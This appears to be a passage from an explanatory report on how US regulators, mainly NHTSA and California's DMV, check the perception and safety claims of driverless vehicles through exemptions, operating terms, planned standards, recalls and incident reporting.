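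- the system's maximum braking and its shortest stopping distance from top speed.

A reviewer could use these answers to check a stopping claim. If the car needs 60 metres to stop but its sensors cover only 50, it is driving too fast. A longer sensor range does not prove that the car can stop in time, because a camera can cover 200 metres and still miss a person in dark clothing at 40. NHTSA asked Tesla for detection distances in fog, smoke and glare, but the guidance does not specifically request them. The guidance is also not binding, and applicants can leave out the items on this list.

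Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless taxi on 30 July 2026. The exemption runs until 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, mirrors, brakes and airbags (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA found that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. But the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that it still wanted to make sure that the driving system "will operate appropriately" (Carrier Management, 2026). The safety finding is therefore weak evidence about perception.

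NHTSA intends to learn about the driving system as it operates. Exemptions used to come with one set of terms, if any, for the life of the vehicle. NHTSA now issues separate "operational authorizations" that it can change, because a service may start small and slow, then later expand to new places and add capabilities.

Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* summarises the first terms. Zoox may not operate in adverse weather and must have trained remote assistants available at all times. It must disclose major software and hardware releases and report monthly on events such as disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations. After an incident, it must provide crash data, video and police reports. NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and Zoox must be able to order every vehicle to stop if danger is imminent.

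This arrangement could work well for comparing test results with performance on the road. If Zoox asked to operate in fog, NHTSA could require fog test results first, allow a small fleet to try it, and check whether the monthly reports matched what the tests predicted. NHTSA would also need to know how far the fleet had driven in fog. Monthly disengagement reports could still miss some failures, because a system that fails to detect an object may not disengage.

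### Planned guidance, standards and laws

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving for the first time since 2017. It plans to release draft chapters one at a time, take comments for at least a year, and then combine the chapters, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists emergency responders, safety management systems, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash as priorities. Safety cases and verification and validation are not among these examples, though later chapters may cover them. Sidley points out that even voluntary guidance can show what NHTSA considers an unreasonable risk, which can influence later investigations.

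Binding standards will take longer. In March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving and scheduled its first request for public comment for October. The agency plans to identify the driving skills a system needs, set a repeatable test for each, and choose metrics that predict and track the related safety outcomes on the road. Tracking those outcomes could show whether cars that pass a test have fewer of the crashes it was meant to prevent.

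NHTSA explains that, by law, such a standard must be practicable and objective, and manufacturers must be able to make sure that their vehicles comply. A requirement to stop for a pedestrian dummy at 30 mph in fog with 50 metres of visibility could qualify if testers can reproduce the fog, but a requirement to have a convincing safety case probably could not, because two reviewers might disagree. It would also be difficult to keep the test scenes secret, so developers could tune their software to pass.

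NHTSA is also funding A2SCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of the standards body SAE, to gather data for the standards. Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. A three-year project begun in July 2026 would finish about six months after that. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, said the consortium should not replace binding federal rules, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

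Applicants to AV STEP, a voluntary programme that NHTSA proposed in January 2025, would have submitted independent assessments of their safety processes, including their safety cases. The proposal (NHTSA, 2024) covered vehicles that could already operate legally as well as those needing exemptions, so companies such as Waymo could have joined. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 25 June 2026, saying that its newer framework and exemption programme served its aims better. Under the exemption guidance, NHTSA asks for outside assessments only if the company already has them, and the guidance does not apply to vehicles that need no exemption.

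In Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act would require a safety case for automated trucks and other commercial vehicles, in which the manufacturer shows that the vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. According to Baker Donelson, the safety case would have to cover sensors, validation tests and the ability to detect vulnerable road users, among other things. The bill passed a House committee in the spring of 2026. The separate SELF DRIVE Act has similar safety-case language for passenger vehicles, but the committee's package did not include it. The Eno Center for Transportation judged that summer that a law on passenger vehicles was unlikely in this Congress, which ends in early January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

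### California's permits

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it operates driverless cars, even if the cars meet every federal standard. A federal exemption does not replace state approval. Zoox still needs state and local permission to charge passengers.

The state updated its permit rules in April 2026. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the update creates a way for automated freight to get permits, revises plans for interaction with emergency workers, and adds requirements for data reporting and emergency response. The Teamsters union has sued, alleging that the DMV did not properly analyse the economic and human costs of allowing automated trucks.

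The emergency rules address the kind of incident in NHTSA's July letter, but a company can plan how firefighters will contact it and move a stopped car without showing that the car will recognise their flares. Eno's summary includes no minimum detection score or set perception test for a permit. Because of the reporting changes, researchers should be careful when comparing California's figures from before and after April 2026.

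### Relying on recalls

Supporters of the American approach can argue that recalls deal with failures that have happened, while a regulator writing tests in advance has to guess which failures will occur. Recalls also apply to every car, with or without an exemption, and a company can update a whole driverless fleet quickly. Soon after NHTSA's letter of 8 July about emergency scenes, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, and Carrier Management had reported the recall by 30 July. Requiring approval before every update could have delayed such a repair.

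The process can be slow. NHTSA opened its Tesla investigation in October 2024, after a pedestrian had died, and 21 months later was still asking how far FSD can detect objects in fog. If Tesla had submitted that information before release, reviewers might have noticed the problem before anyone was hurt. Morrison has stressed that the agency should not wait for problems to occur, according to an NHTSA report to Congress (2026).

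A recall also depends on a correct diagnosis of the fault. Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after a recall meant to prevent it.

Recalls work best for frequent, minor failures, which reveal a defect before it does much harm. They protect poorly against rare failures that kill someone the first time they happen. For those, NHTSA would need evidence before release, at least for conditions such as fog and glare that every developer knows about.

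### Demands that could expose a mismatch

To find out whether tests predict what happens on the road, a regulator needs test results and road data for the same software in the same conditions. Suppose a company's tests predict one late detection for every 1,000 pedestrians in fog, but the true rate is three. Over 20,000 such encounters, the company would expect 20 late detections but have about 60, which is far too many to be chance.

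The crash record would probably not show this. If one late detection in 100 leads to a crash, the tests predict 0.2 crashes and the true average is 0.6. The chance of no crash is then 55% (e^−0.6), and a single crash would not prove the tests wrong.

| Demand | Could it reveal a mismatch? |
|---|---|
| Self-certification | No, because no standard tests the system's perception |
| Standing General Order | Rarely, because companies report crashes without test results |
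| Requests to Tesla | Yes for individual crashes, but not for rates in fog, because the mileage is not divided by weather |
| Exemption guidance | Partly, if the applicant submits thresholds and test results that NHTSA can later compare with incidents |
| Zoox's operating terms | Partly, because NHTSA gets regular reports and crash video, though disengagements can miss undetected objects |
| Safety case for trucks | Possibly, if reviewers can compare its claims with later crash reports |
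| California's crash reports | Rarely, because they seldom show which part of the software failed |

NHTSA could get closer to an answer by asking every driverless fleet to report late detections and the number of encounters in each kind of weather. But companies would still count only the objects their cars eventually detected. NHTSA is researching one possible solution, a "ground-truth trip recorder" that works independently of the driving system. If the recorder logged a pedestrian and the car did not, investigators would have evidence of a missed object even if nobody was hurt.
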